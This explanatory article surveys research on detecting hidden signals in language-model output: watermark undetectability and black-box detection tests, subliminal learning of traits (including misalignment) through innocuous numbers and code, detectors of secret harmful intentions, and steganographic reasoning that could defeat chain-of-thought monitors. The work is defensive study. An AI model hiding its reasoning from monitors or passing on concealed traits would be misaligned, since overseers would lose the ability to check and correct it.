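Text from a language model removes the sender's main difficulty, which is not knowing P exactly. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates the probability of every possible next token before choosing one. Whoever runs the model therefore knows P exactly for its text, which nobody does for photographs.

Companies can use this knowledge to add a *watermark*, a signal that lets anyone with the key recognise the model's text. The weaker observer is now a user without the key who wants to know whether a model's replies are watermarked. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024) proved in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* that, if one-way functions exist, any language model can be given a watermark that this observer cannot feasibly detect.

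In their definition, the observer can choose each prompt freely after seeing earlier replies, and can compare the replies with those of the original model. The watermark is *undetectable* if no observer who runs in polynomial time has more than a negligible advantage in telling the watermarked model from the original. This also guarantees that users can't notice any loss of quality, since noticing one would be a way to detect the watermark.

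Someone with the key can still recognise marked text. The proof guarantees *completeness*, meaning the key holder almost never misses a marked reply generated with enough randomness, and *soundness*, meaning text written independently of the key almost never triggers the detector. Christ and colleagues consider soundness essential because false accusations harm students.

They measure randomness by the *empirical entropy* of a reply. A reply that the original model would give with probability p has an empirical entropy of −log₂ p bits. For example, a reply that the model gives half the time has one bit, and one that it always gives has none.

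A reply with very little entropy can't carry an undetectable watermark. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" half the time. Soundness means that a randomly chosen key almost never flags "yes". If the key holder also had to recognise every "yes" from the marked model, that model could almost never say "yes", and an observer who asked the question ten times would notice. The same argument applies to any reply common enough that an observer could see its frequency change. Long replies avoid the problem because each one is so rare that nobody will see it twice.

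The entropy the theorem requires is proportional to λ√L, where λ is the key's length and L is the text's length. The √L factor arises because the signal has to stand out from chance fluctuations, which grow with the square root of the text's length, as in coin tosses. The entropy of ordinary prose grows roughly in proportion to its length, so a text four times as long has about four times the entropy, but the theorem requires only twice as much. Sufficiently long prose therefore has enough entropy, but a short factual answer usually doesn't.

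Christ and colleagues explain that applying Hopper's definition to a language model gives undetectability. But the steganographic systems they knew of relied on assumptions about how random the channel was. A watermark can't rely on those assumptions, because it has to stay hidden even from an observer who deliberately asks questions with only one possible answer. Their scheme therefore leaves text unmarked until the reply has used enough randomness, which it measures from the model's probabilities.

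The theorem compares marked text only with unmarked text from the same model. An observer may still be able to tell that a machine wrote the text, and the theorem has the same limits as other results based on one-way functions.

### Robustness and forgery

The original scheme lets the key holder recognise a text only if a large block of it is unchanged. Later schemes tolerate more editing but need more randomness in each token. In 2026, Mazor, Morgan and Pass reduced this requirement in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*. In their scheme, a fixed share of the tokens in a long passage must have one bit of entropy each, however large the model's vocabulary. The key holder can still recognise the passage after almost half its tokens are randomly replaced. Their proof assumes that no fast method can find the secret subset in a version of the noisy parity problem described earlier. This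 assumption is stronger than the existence of one-way functions.

A key holder who finds a watermark may also draw the wrong conclusion about who wrote the text. Soundness protects people who write independently of the key, but someone who has seen marked replies isn't independent of it. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, point out that such a person might produce harmful text that triggers the detector to frame the model's owner. Soundness also doesn't protect an honest writer who heavily reworks a model's reply.

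Lin and colleagues constructed the first undetectable watermark that is both robust to substitutions and *unforgeable*. Unforgeable means that no feasible attacker can trigger the detector with text that is very different from every marked reply the attacker has seen. The detector also recovers the original passage behind the flagged text, so a teacher could see how much a student had changed.

### Testing real schemes without the key

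In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) tested how detectable practical watermarking schemes were to an ordinary user. This user could send prompts and read replies but had no access to the model's probabilities, its settings or an unwatermarked copy. The researchers designed a test for each of three common families of watermark and ran the tests on seven scheme variants and seven open models.

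**Red-green watermarks** make the model favour certain tokens, called green, at each step. The key and the last few tokens determine which ones are green, so earlier text doesn't affect the bias. Gloaguen and colleagues asked each model to finish a sentence with a random fruit from a list of four. They varied the opening words, such as "I bought", and put a repeated digit just before the missing fruit.

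An unmarked model may tend to choose "mangoes", but changing the digit shouldn't affect that tendency much. In a marked model, one digit may make "mangoes" green and another may not, and the effect will be similar across all the openings. The test counts these consistent shifts, then shuffles the results many times to find out how often chance alone would produce as many.

**Fixed-sampling watermarks** leave the model's probabilities unchanged but take their randomness from a fixed secret list. For each reply, the scheme picks a random starting position in the list. The same prompt and starting position always give the same reply, so a list with K positions allows at most K different replies to one prompt.

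The chance that n replies all miss a particular position is (1 − 1/K)^n. If every position gives a different reply, the expected number of distinct replies is therefore

K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)^n).

With 256 positions and 1,000 queries, the expected number of different replies is about 251. An unmarked model asked for 50 tokens of an open-ended story should give nearly 1,000. Even with 2,048 positions, more than the number of queries, the expected number is 791, still far fewer than an unmarked model should give.

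An observer who was sure that natural replies never repeat would need far fewer queries, because a single repeat would be proof. With 256 positions, 20 queries give a better than even chance of a repeat, and with 2,048 positions it takes 54. Gloaguen and colleagues used 1,000 queries and compared the whole curve of distinct replies with that of a model that never repeats. They also estimated the length of the list from the same data. For five models with 256 positions, their estimates ranged from 256 to 259.

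A fixed-sampling model reuses its randomness, but each reply still follows the unwatermarked distribution P exactly, so no test of a single reply can reveal the watermark. An observer can detect the reuse only by comparing several replies. Codebreakers exposed the Venona cables in much the same way, by comparing messages encrypted with duplicate pads.

**Cache-augmented watermarks** keep a record of recent contexts and switch the watermark off whenever a context recurs. This avoids repeating the same bias, but it makes the model behave differently the second time. Gloaguen and colleagues asked models to repeat an unusual string of text and then choose between two fruits. They sent one query to put the string in the cache, then 75 more to measure the model's preference without the watermark. They then asked another 75 times with an empty cache, so that the watermark was active. If the two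 sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain, they concluded that the model had a cache-augmented watermark.

None of the tests cost much. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated the costs below from OpenAI's November 2024 prices for GPT-4o. The power figures are for the 5% significance level.

| Family | What gives it away | Queries | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | Preferences that shift with the last few tokens | about 8,100 | $2.43 | 54–100% on five models |
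| Fixed-sampling | Repeated replies | 1,000 | $0.28 | 100% on all seven models |
| Cache-augmented | Different answers once a context is in the cache | 150 | $0.10 | 56–100% on all seven models |

The red-green test was less reliable on the other two models. On Qwen2-7B, it missed the watermark in two of eight settings, with median p-values of 0.12 and 0.18. For Yi1.5-9B, the published tables contradict each other. In three settings, they show no detections at the 5% level but a detection every time at the stricter 1% level, which is impossible. The median p-values for those settings are close to zero, so the mistake is probably in the 5% figures.

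On unmarked models, the false alarm rate for a single test should have been about 5%, but it reached 10% in two cases. An observer who runs all three tests has to allow for extra false alarms, as with suites of randomness tests, but repeating a test that gives a suspicious result takes few resources.

Gloaguen and colleagues also tried switching the watermark off for every second reply. On Llama 3 8B, the median p-value stayed below 0.05 in eight of nine watermarked settings and was 0.058 in the ninth.

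### Models that companies had released

In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues applied the tests to three commercial models: GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135, so they found no evidence of a watermark in any of the models. In the repetition test, they asked Claude 3 for 75 tokens instead of 50 because its replies were less varied, and shorter ones might have repeated even without a watermark. In the cache test, they had to guess how often a company would clear its cache, and assumed every 1,000 seconds.

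After Gloaguen and colleagues finished the first version of their paper, Google DeepMind added a watermark called SynthID-Text to the web and app versions of Gemini and later released its code. SynthID-Text chooses tokens by a new method, a kind of tournament, which acts like a bias that varies with the context. When Gloaguen and colleagues added it to an open model, Gemma-7B, the red-green test detected it with a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. The test worked only if the number of repeated digits matched the context length SynthID-Text uses, but an observer can estimate this length from the model's replies.

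The researchers found no sign of SynthID-Text in Gemini 1.5 Flash when they used it through Google's API, which matched Google's statement about where it had deployed the watermark. They did not test the web version, where they would have had to collect thousands of replies by hand.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because companies have since replaced all of these models. They also show that a negative result doesn't rule out a watermark, since the model might have one from a different family or one that the test lacked the power to detect.

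### Why the tests do not refute the proofs

Christ and colleagues proved that an undetectable watermark was possible. Gloaguen and colleagues later concluded that current schemes were more detectable than people had believed. The two results are compatible because none of the schemes in the later study's main tests had the guarantee that Christ and colleagues proved for theirs.

Red-green schemes deliberately change the model's distribution so that the key holder can recognise the text. Their designers limit the size of the change but don't claim to eliminate it. With enough queries, an observer without the key should be able to detect it, just as they could detect a biased coin by flipping it enough times.

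The designers of the other two families did aim to preserve the distribution, but their guarantees were limited. The guarantee for fixed sampling covers one reply at a time, so it doesn't rule out the repetition test, which uses many. Christ and colleagues had already pointed out that these schemes create noticeable correlations between replies. They also noted that the guarantee for Scott Aaronson's scheme holds only if no two replies share a run of tokens of a certain length. An observer who can choose the prompts can break that condition by making the model repeat itself.

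Cache-augmented schemes preserve the distribution only if they never watermark the same context twice. That would require a perfect, permanent record of every context the model has seen. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that a company would have to clear its cache fairly often, because the key holder has more trouble recognising text as more contexts go unmarked. After each clearing, an observer can get another marked answer in the same context.

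A feasible test that detected a correct implementation of Christ and colleagues' own scheme would be a much more serious result, because by their proof it would also break the one-way function behind the scheme. Gloaguen and colleagues did not run their tests on this scheme because others had found that it generated text too slowly to be practical. Instead, they modified Aaronson's scheme to mark a token only when the tokens just before it had been random enough. As they raised this threshold, their test quickly lost power, while the key holder's detector weakened more slowly. They call this result preliminary and leave open whether a practical watermark can be both hard to detect and strong.

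So the proofs don't show that any commercial watermark is undetectable, and the tests don't show that every watermark can be found. A company has to decide whether it can afford a scheme that comes with a proof. The tests are worth a few dollars to an observer without the key, because the company may well have chosen a cheaper scheme.

All three tests require access to the model, so a teacher who has only an essay can't run them. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) presents a more recent method that works on existing text and is meant for independent auditors. The auditor doesn't need the key or the details of the scheme, but does need reference samples both with and without the watermark. The method measures which group the suspect text resembles more, so samples from P and Q take the place of the key. It works less well on schemes designed to distort the text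 as little as possible, because the two groups are then more alike. If the scheme were undetectable in Christ and colleagues' sense, no feasible comparison of the samples would help.

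## Detecting traits carried in AI-generated numbers and text

A company that watermarks its model's text chooses the signal and keeps the key, but language models can also leave patterns in their output that nobody chose and that have no key. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that one model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when the output has no visible connection with the trait. They called this effect *subliminal learning*. Nature published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

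### A love of owls in lists of numbers

The experiment begins with two copies of the same language model. The researchers turn one copy into a *teacher* by giving it a system prompt (a standing instruction) that says it loves owls, thinks about them constantly and should let this show in its answers. They give it a few numbers and ask it to continue the list with up to ten more, none longer than three digits. They discard any reply that isn't a plain list of numbers. The other copy, the *student*, never sees the instruction and trains only on the lists. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reran the experiment with the original code. Its teachers wrote 30,000 lists each, and each student trained on 10,000 that passed the filter.

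Afterwards, the researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students trained on lists from a teacher with no favourite. The control is needed because training on any lists of numbers might change a model's answers.

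A teacher model can pass on harmful traits in the same way. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Cloud and colleagues also found the same effect with computer code and worked solutions to maths problems, after keeping only solutions that were correct and looked harmless.

The pattern in these lists was a by-product of the way they were produced, like the duplicate pages in the Soviet one-time pads. The system prompt told the teacher to express its love of owls, but nobody designed a code or told the teacher how to express that love in numbers. The effect also occurred when the teacher got its trait from extra training (*fine-tuning*) instead of an instruction.

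### Why the two models have to match

The trait usually passes from teacher to student only if both started as the same model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. The trait did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

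They also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. A network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student now takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

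Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher or, if the two outputs already agree, doesn't move it at all.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Its output for an input (u, v) is au + bv. Suppose that acquiring the trait raised the teacher's a by 1 and its b by 2.

- On the input (3, 1), the teacher's output is 5 higher than the student's. The student's weights move in proportion to (3, 1), so both rise.
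- On the input (3, −1), the teacher's output is 1 higher and the student's weights move in proportion to (3, −1). This lowers b, which is the wrong direction, but a rises by enough that the step as a whole still points towards the teacher.
- On the input (2, −1), the outputs agree and the student learns nothing.

None of these inputs has to concern the trait. In a real network, the argument holds approximately, and only when the changes from shared starting weights are small. Two networks with different starting weights can do the same calculation in different ways, so a student that copies the teacher's outputs may not acquire its trait. Madl (2026) points out in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the theorem establishes whether a trait can be passed on, but not how much of it will be.

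Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They gave the network extra outputs that had no meaning and played no part in the teacher's training. They then trained a student, which had the same random starting weights as the teacher, to copy only those extra outputs on images of random noise. The student could recognise digits well above chance, although it had never trained on a digit.

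### Failed attempts to see the trait

Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait in the teacher's output. They asked language models to classify the output, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether the model would pick up the trait without training, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods worked reliably. The researchers concluded that the patterns were specific to one model and had no meaning that another reader could recognise.

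van der Weijden and colleagues tried a simple statistical classifier, a logistic regression, which they trained to tell lists by a panda-loving teacher from lists by a control teacher. Its AUC was only 0.53. Both teachers had the same obvious habits, such as a fondness for numbers with consecutive digits like 123 and 678. The researchers concluded that the two sets of lists were not meaningfully separable. That is a fair description of single lists, but a student trains on thousands of them.

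The replication confirmed the basic effect, but the effect varied greatly. After training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, a Qwen student named Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of replies, compared with about 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals. Lists of chess moves usually had a weaker effect than numbers. A third model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed.

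### A dispute over the fine-tuning method

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model's own weights and training a small add-on. The *rank* of the add-on limits how complicated a change it can make. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was weak or absent when the rank was too low or too high, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

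In one of their experiments, the researchers trained Qwen models on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before this training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. Afterwards, the figure was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The 50% result came from students given the same default system prompt in training and testing. When the researchers removed the prompt for the test, the rank-32 figure fell to 13%.

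The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. This may explain some of the failures in the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, who used rank 8 throughout. Other details of the training setup must matter too. Two groups used LoRA on Llama 3.1, and Nief and colleagues saw no effect, but in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), the students named the teacher's favourite animal almost every time.

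The claim in the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too broad. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes customers' models, so nobody outside the company knows whether the GPT-4.1 results depended on LoRA. The small digit-reading network didn't use LoRA. Madl trained all the weights of ordinary language models and still found that traits passed from teacher to student, though mostly in a different set-up, where the student copied the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished lists. Training on lists of numbers produced a small effect.

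The dispute is about students, but an observer needs to know whether the data contains a pattern. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovered the teacher's system prompt from the data, whether or not students trained on it acquired the trait. A student's failure to acquire a trait is therefore only weak evidence that the data contained no pattern, although a student that does acquire one is evidence that it did.

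### What activations and gradients reveal

An observer with a copy of the starting model can look inside it as it reads the data. Hadley and Gultepe did this with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first looked at the models' *activations*, the numbers a network calculates on the way to its output. They averaged the activations over 512 lists from a teacher with a favourite animal and over 512 control lists, and found no trace of the animal in the difference between the two averages.

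They then looked at *gradients*, which show how the activations would have to change for the model to predict the data better. Here they did find a trace, but only for teachers given their trait by *steering*, not by a system prompt. Steering means adding a fixed pattern of activations, the steering vector, that makes a model favour a particular animal. For the steered teachers, the average gradient tended to point in the direction of the right animal's steering vector. The match was clearer in Gemma than in Llama.

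Even the successful test relied on a list of candidates. Hadley and Gultepe knew the steering vectors in advance, and they doubt that they could have identified the animals without that knowledge. Radio astronomers who use matched filtering have the same difficulty, since they can find only the waveforms their templates were made for.

The form of the pattern is still unclear. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, which made the effect 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. If the pattern depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, noise should have weakened the effect. They infer that accidental connections in the weights play a large part. They also failed to reproduce the effect of a system prompt by training a single steering vector on the prompted teacher's data. But *Subliminal Learning Is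 Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that one direction in a prompted teacher's activations accounted for nearly all the effect. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its lists almost stopped the trait from passing on, and adding it to an unprompted teacher was enough to pass the trait on.

### Scoring outputs under two descriptions of their author

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, had more success by calculating a likelihood ratio. The detector uses a *base model*, a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to be an assistant. The detector works in four steps.

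1. The observer writes two short descriptions of the possible author. One might introduce a series of dialogues with an assistant that loves owls, and the other a series with an assistant that loves trains.
2. The observer puts each description in front of the request for numbers and uses the base model to calculate how probable the list x is as the assistant's reply.
3. The score for the list is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, log P(x | owls) − log P(x | trains).
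4. The observer adds up the scores of all the lists from that author. A high total favours owls, and a low one favours trains.

The base model never has to give an opinion about who wrote the list, and the observer needs no labelled examples.

Amram generated 1,000 lists from Olmo 3 7B, an open model, with a system prompt about owls, and another 1,000 with a system prompt about trains. The detector's AUC was 0.62 with a single list, 0.84 with ten, and 0.96 with 30. Reruns on other samples of lists gave AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 with 30 lists.

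For comparison, Amram showed two assistant models the two system prompts and one list at a time, asked which prompt had produced the list, and added up each model's answers in the same way. With 30 lists, GPT-4.1 reached an AUC of 0.68, and the Olmo model that had written the lists reached only 0.61.

The detector's improvement is about what independent evidence should produce. As with repeated coin tosses, adding up 30 scores makes the average gap between the two authors √30, or about 5.5, times larger relative to the random scatter. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC for k lists is

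AUC(k) = Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(AUC(1))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.62 corresponds to a z of 0.305. Multiplying by √30 gives 1.67, and Φ(1.67) is about 0.95. For ten lists, the formula gives 0.83. Both figures are within 0.01 of what Amram measured in the main experiment.

Van der Weijden and colleagues' classifier got an AUC of 0.53 on single lists. If that figure reflects a real difference and not chance, then by the same formula, adding up the classifier's scores would give an AUC of about 0.77 with 100 lists and 0.99 with 1,000, which is still far fewer than the 10,000 lists their students trained on.

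By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no detector can do better than one that uses the true probabilities. Amram estimated this limit by scoring the lists with the model that generated them, using the real system prompts. This gave an AUC of 0.88 for a single list, so the base model had detected only part of the available evidence.

### Where the detector is weaker

An observer usually wants to know whether an author has any hidden trait, not which of two it has. When the choice was between the owl trait and no trait, the detector's AUC was 0.54 with one list and 0.70 with 30. At that rate, the detector would need roughly 270 lists to reach 0.95.

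With 30 lists, the assistant models did worse than chance on this task, with an AUC of 0.02 for Olmo and 0.21 for GPT-4.1. An AUC of 0.02 means Olmo separated the two authors almost perfectly but nearly always picked the wrong one. Someone with a few labelled examples could have reversed its answers and done far better than the base model, but without them an observer would have been misled.

Amram also tested hidden intentions. One system prompt gave the model a secret desire to harm the user, and another gave it a secret desire to become the user's closest friend. Both prompts included an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest because there was no opportunity to act on the desire. The detector could not distinguish lists of numbers generated under the two prompts, with an AUC of 0.52 from 30 lists.

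It did much better on written answers to everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Amram first removed answers that contained words like "harm" or "secret" and any that an AI judge flagged as harmful or odd. With 30 of the remaining answers, its AUC was 0.94 for distinguishing secret harm from no system prompt, while the assistant models scored 0.48 and 0.36. Its AUC for distinguishing secret harm from secret friendship was 0.88.

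The AUC of 0.88 is better evidence than the 0.94 that the detector can detect a harmful intention. When Amram replaced the description of secret harm with one that mentioned only "a hidden intention", the AUC against no system prompt was still 0.95. The same description also separated owl-loving authors, who had no hidden intention, from those with no prompt, with an AUC of 1.00. The detector was mostly picking up that the author had been given some instruction.

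The detector also worked across model families on these answers. A Qwen base model could pick out the secretly harmful Olmo author with an AUC of 0.82. Detecting a pattern may be easier than acquiring a trait from it, which could explain why this worked even though traits rarely pass between different models. The small part of the pattern that all models share can add up over many answers. Written answers can also carry more of a shared pattern than numbers can, through tone and word choice.

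### The need for the right hypotheses

The detector can only compare descriptions that the observer has thought of. If neither description in a pair is right, the detector still produces a score, which may favor either one. When Amram scored the secretly harmful and secretly friendly authors with pairs of descriptions about animals, the AUC was between 0.31 and 0.33, well below chance, even though the descriptions had nothing to do with either author.

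A nearly right description can still be useful. On Olmo's lists of numbers, a description of an owl lover separated owls from trains with an AUC of 0.91. A description of a bird lover reached 0.85, and one of an animal lover or a dog lover reached 0.72 to 0.73. An observer could therefore start with broad categories and narrow them down, at least for numbers. On written answers, the broad and narrow descriptions performed similarly.

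An observer can also compare more than two descriptions. When choosing among six possible system prompts, the detector was right 50% of the time from ten written answers and 56% of the time from 30, compared with 17% for guessing. Amram had to leave out the description "helpful, harmless and honest" because the base model assigns it the highest probability for anything an assistant writes. The omission matters because that description is the innocent explanation an observer would most like to test.

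The scores also exaggerate the evidence. Amram found that a score typically had to be multiplied by about 0.3 to reflect the actual strength of the evidence. A total of 10 appears to favour one author by about 22,000 to 1, but after that correction it favours them by only about 20 to 1. The correction varied by a factor of seven between comparisons. An observer can work it out by giving the suspect model each candidate system prompt and scoring the results, but a correction from another model or pair of descriptions doesn't apply. Without the right correction, an observer can rank authors by suspicion but can't say how likely any of them is to have the trait.

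The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* searches for the prompt that makes the data most probable under the teacher's own model, and then puts the result into words. The observer doesn't need a list of candidate traits, but does need access to the teacher's model. Amram's detector can use a base model from another company instead.

All the hidden intentions Amram studied came from system prompts given to fairly small models. An intention that a developer trains into a model may leave different patterns, and Amram notes that other researchers' audits of a model with a trained-in secret loyalty had largely failed.

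### Examining the student instead of the data

Sometimes the data contain nothing to find. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animals without a teacher, by choosing which uniformly random numbers counted in training. An observer who tested only the numbers could not have detected the trait, but could instead examine the training process or the trained models.

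Madl found that the success of such an audit depends on which part of the network carries the trait. In the small digit-reading network, the inner weights carry it, and an observer can predict before training whether a student will acquire it by measuring the angle between the student's first training step and the change that gave the teacher its trait. In the two-weight example, the cosine of this angle is 0.71 for the input (3, 1) and 0.14 for the input (3, −1), so the first input should pass on more of the trait. When Madl used 54 kinds of random noise as inputs, the cosine had a rank correlation of 0.95 with how well the student later recognised digits, and an AUC of 0.997 for predicting which inputs would pass on the ability.

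The cosine test is unreliable for detecting a preference for a particular word in a full-sized language model. It had an AUC of 0.94 in one family of models but 0.49, no better than guessing, in another. Madl had students copy a teacher's probabilities for every word except its favourite, yet the student's probability for that word still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%. The model's last layer represents related words in similar ways, so a student that learns to favour "six" and "eight" also comes to favour "seven". Separately trained models share many of these similarities, so the student picked up the preference even when its starting weights differed from the teacher's.

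Such a preference is easy to detect after training. Madl compared each student's word probabilities with those of students trained without the trait and looked for the word whose probability had risen most unusually. This test had an AUC of 0.999 in one model family and 0.996 in another, and the favourite word ranked in the top five for all 32 students. The observer doesn't need to know the word in advance, but does need the comparison students, which supply the natural distribution P. With 30 comparison students, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 6.7%.

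None of Madl's audits of the finished student could identify conditional behaviours, which a model shows only in certain situations and which the network's inner layers mainly carried. A clean result from an audit designed for word preferences is therefore little evidence that a model lacks other traits. An observer who doesn't know what kind of trait to expect also doesn't know which audit to trust, and Madl found no way to work that out in advance. The training prompts in these experiments still included the relevant situations, so the experiments don't show that conditional behaviours can pass through unrelated data.

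Asking the student about only one suspected trait can also mislead. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports how training on each teacher's output changed the probability of 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, data from a teacher that loved emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

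The result can even depend on how the developer stores the model. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) trained students on numbers from a panda-loving teacher. At 16 bits, the students answered "panda" about 55% of the time, against 17% for controls. One method of rounding to 4 bits raised the students' rate to about 64%, and another lowered it to about 29%, while the controls hardly changed. The two methods introduced rounding errors of almost the same size. Rounding affected students much less when they had learned the preference from text about pandas, so an audit at one precision is a particularly poor guide to a model's behavior at another when the trait came from numbers.

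## Detecting hidden content by its effect on a reader

Developers check a language model's reasoning for signs of harmful plans, and a model that could hide part of its reasoning in ordinary-looking text would defeat that check. An observer testing for a watermark or a hidden trait usually has something to compare the model with, such as replies without the watermark or students trained without the trait. Developers monitoring reasoning have no such sample, so Anwar and colleagues propose measuring how much the text helps different readers.

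### No certified sample of innocent reasoning

An auditor could collect 10,000 pieces of a model's reasoning, treat them as normal, and flag anything that differs from them. But if the model already uses a code, the sample will contain coded reasoning, and the auditor can't remove it without the detector they are trying to build. If a share c of the sample is coded, the total variation distance between the sample and coded reasoning is only (1 − c) times the distance between innocent and coded reasoning. If the latter distance is 0.5, a test that flags 1% of the sample can catch at most 51% of coded reasoning when the sample is clean, 26% when half of it is coded, and 1% when all of it is.

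A sample from another model may not be suitable either, because models differ in style. Many researchers instead ask a language model whether the reasoning looks suspicious or illegible, but wording is an unreliable sign of hidden content. For example, OpenAI's o3 model has written reasoning with very odd word choices, which might be a code or a harmless by-product of training.

### Usable information

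The alternative builds on a measure from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's example, an opponent's encrypted messages contain a lot of Shannon information about the opponent's plans, but a reader who can't break the cipher can't use it.

Let Y be what the reader wants to predict, Z the message, and V the set of prediction methods the reader is able to use. After reading Z, a method f gives the correct answer a probability f[Z](Y). The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any available method achieves,

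H_V(Y | Z) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[Z](Y)],

and the *usable information* in the message is the reduction in uncertainty it brings:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

Suppose a meeting is equally likely to be at noon or midnight, and a message enciphered like String B gives the time. A reader without the key assigns each time a probability of one half both before and after seeing the message, so their uncertainty stays at one bit and they gain no usable information. A reader with the key becomes certain of the time and gains one bit of usable information.

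Xu and colleagues require that a reader can always ignore the message, so usable information is never negative. Computation can increase usable information but not Shannon information. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no Shannon information but makes the message usable to many more readers. Like epiplexity, usable information depends on the reader's abilities, but it measures only what helps answer one particular question.

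Anwar and colleagues replace the logarithm with any score the auditor cares about. Probabilities from different language models are hard to compare fairly, and an auditor is usually more interested in how often each model is right. If U_V(Y | X) is the best average score a reader can achieve from the task X alone, and U_V(Y | X, Z) is the best with the message as well, the generalised usable information is

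U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X).

When the score is accuracy, this is simply how many percentage points the message adds.

### The steganographic gap

The auditor compares two readers. The *receiver* may know the code, and for AI reasoning it is normally the model that wrote the text. The other reader is a *trusted model* of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both answer the same questions with and without the text, and neither may write out any further reasoning. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between their gains,

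Δ = I_receiver − I_trusted,

and the *normalised gap* is Δ / I_receiver.

Suppose the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 60% to 90% and the trusted model's from 60% to 65%. The gains are 30 and 5 points, so the gap is 25 points. The normalised gap is 25/30, or 0.83, which means the trusted model's gain was 83% smaller than the receiver's.

The normalised gap can mislead when the receiver gains very little. If the trusted model gains nothing, the normalised gap is 1 whether the receiver gains one point or 40. An auditor therefore needs to look at the receiver's gain as well.

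The gap is also an average over many questions, so an auditor can use it as evidence that a model uses a code, but not to identify which pieces of reasoning contain it. If the auditor measures the four accuracies in the example independently, a 25-point gap needs about 115 questions to reach three standard deviations, and a 2.5-point gap needs more than 10,000.

### Tests on simulated codes

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether 34 models could work on a hidden problem inside a text that answered an unrelated question. Even the frontier models of the time did worse this way than when they wrote meaningless filler. Anwar and colleagues therefore had to simulate hidden reasoning to test their measure.

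One experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, as the trusted reader and the receiver. On school maths problems, the model answered 32% correctly without written reasoning and 91% with it. The researchers spelled out the numbers in words and then enciphered a share of the words in the trusted copy's text, while the receiver saw the original. With no words enciphered, both copies gained about 59 points. With half enciphered, the trusted copy gained 35 points and the normalised gap was 0.41. With 90% enciphered, the trusted copy gained nothing and the normalised gap was 1. This confirms that the measure responds to how much of a text a reader can understand, but the researchers had created the difference between the readers by enciphering one reader's text.

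In the next test, the researchers trained small models to track a coin through a series of flips, using codewords for heads and tails in their reasoning. One model, whose code had four codewords, gained 52 points from its own reasoning. A model that had learned no codewords gained only about 4 points from the same reasoning, for a normalised gap of 0.92. A model that knew two of the four codewords gained 37 points, which reduced the gap to 0.29. When the same model played both parts, the gap was close to zero.

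The number of codewords the trusted reader lacked did not determine the gap. The normalised gap was 0.70 when the receiver had two codewords and the trusted reader had none, although the difference was again two codewords. Having half of a code probably makes the rest easier to infer.

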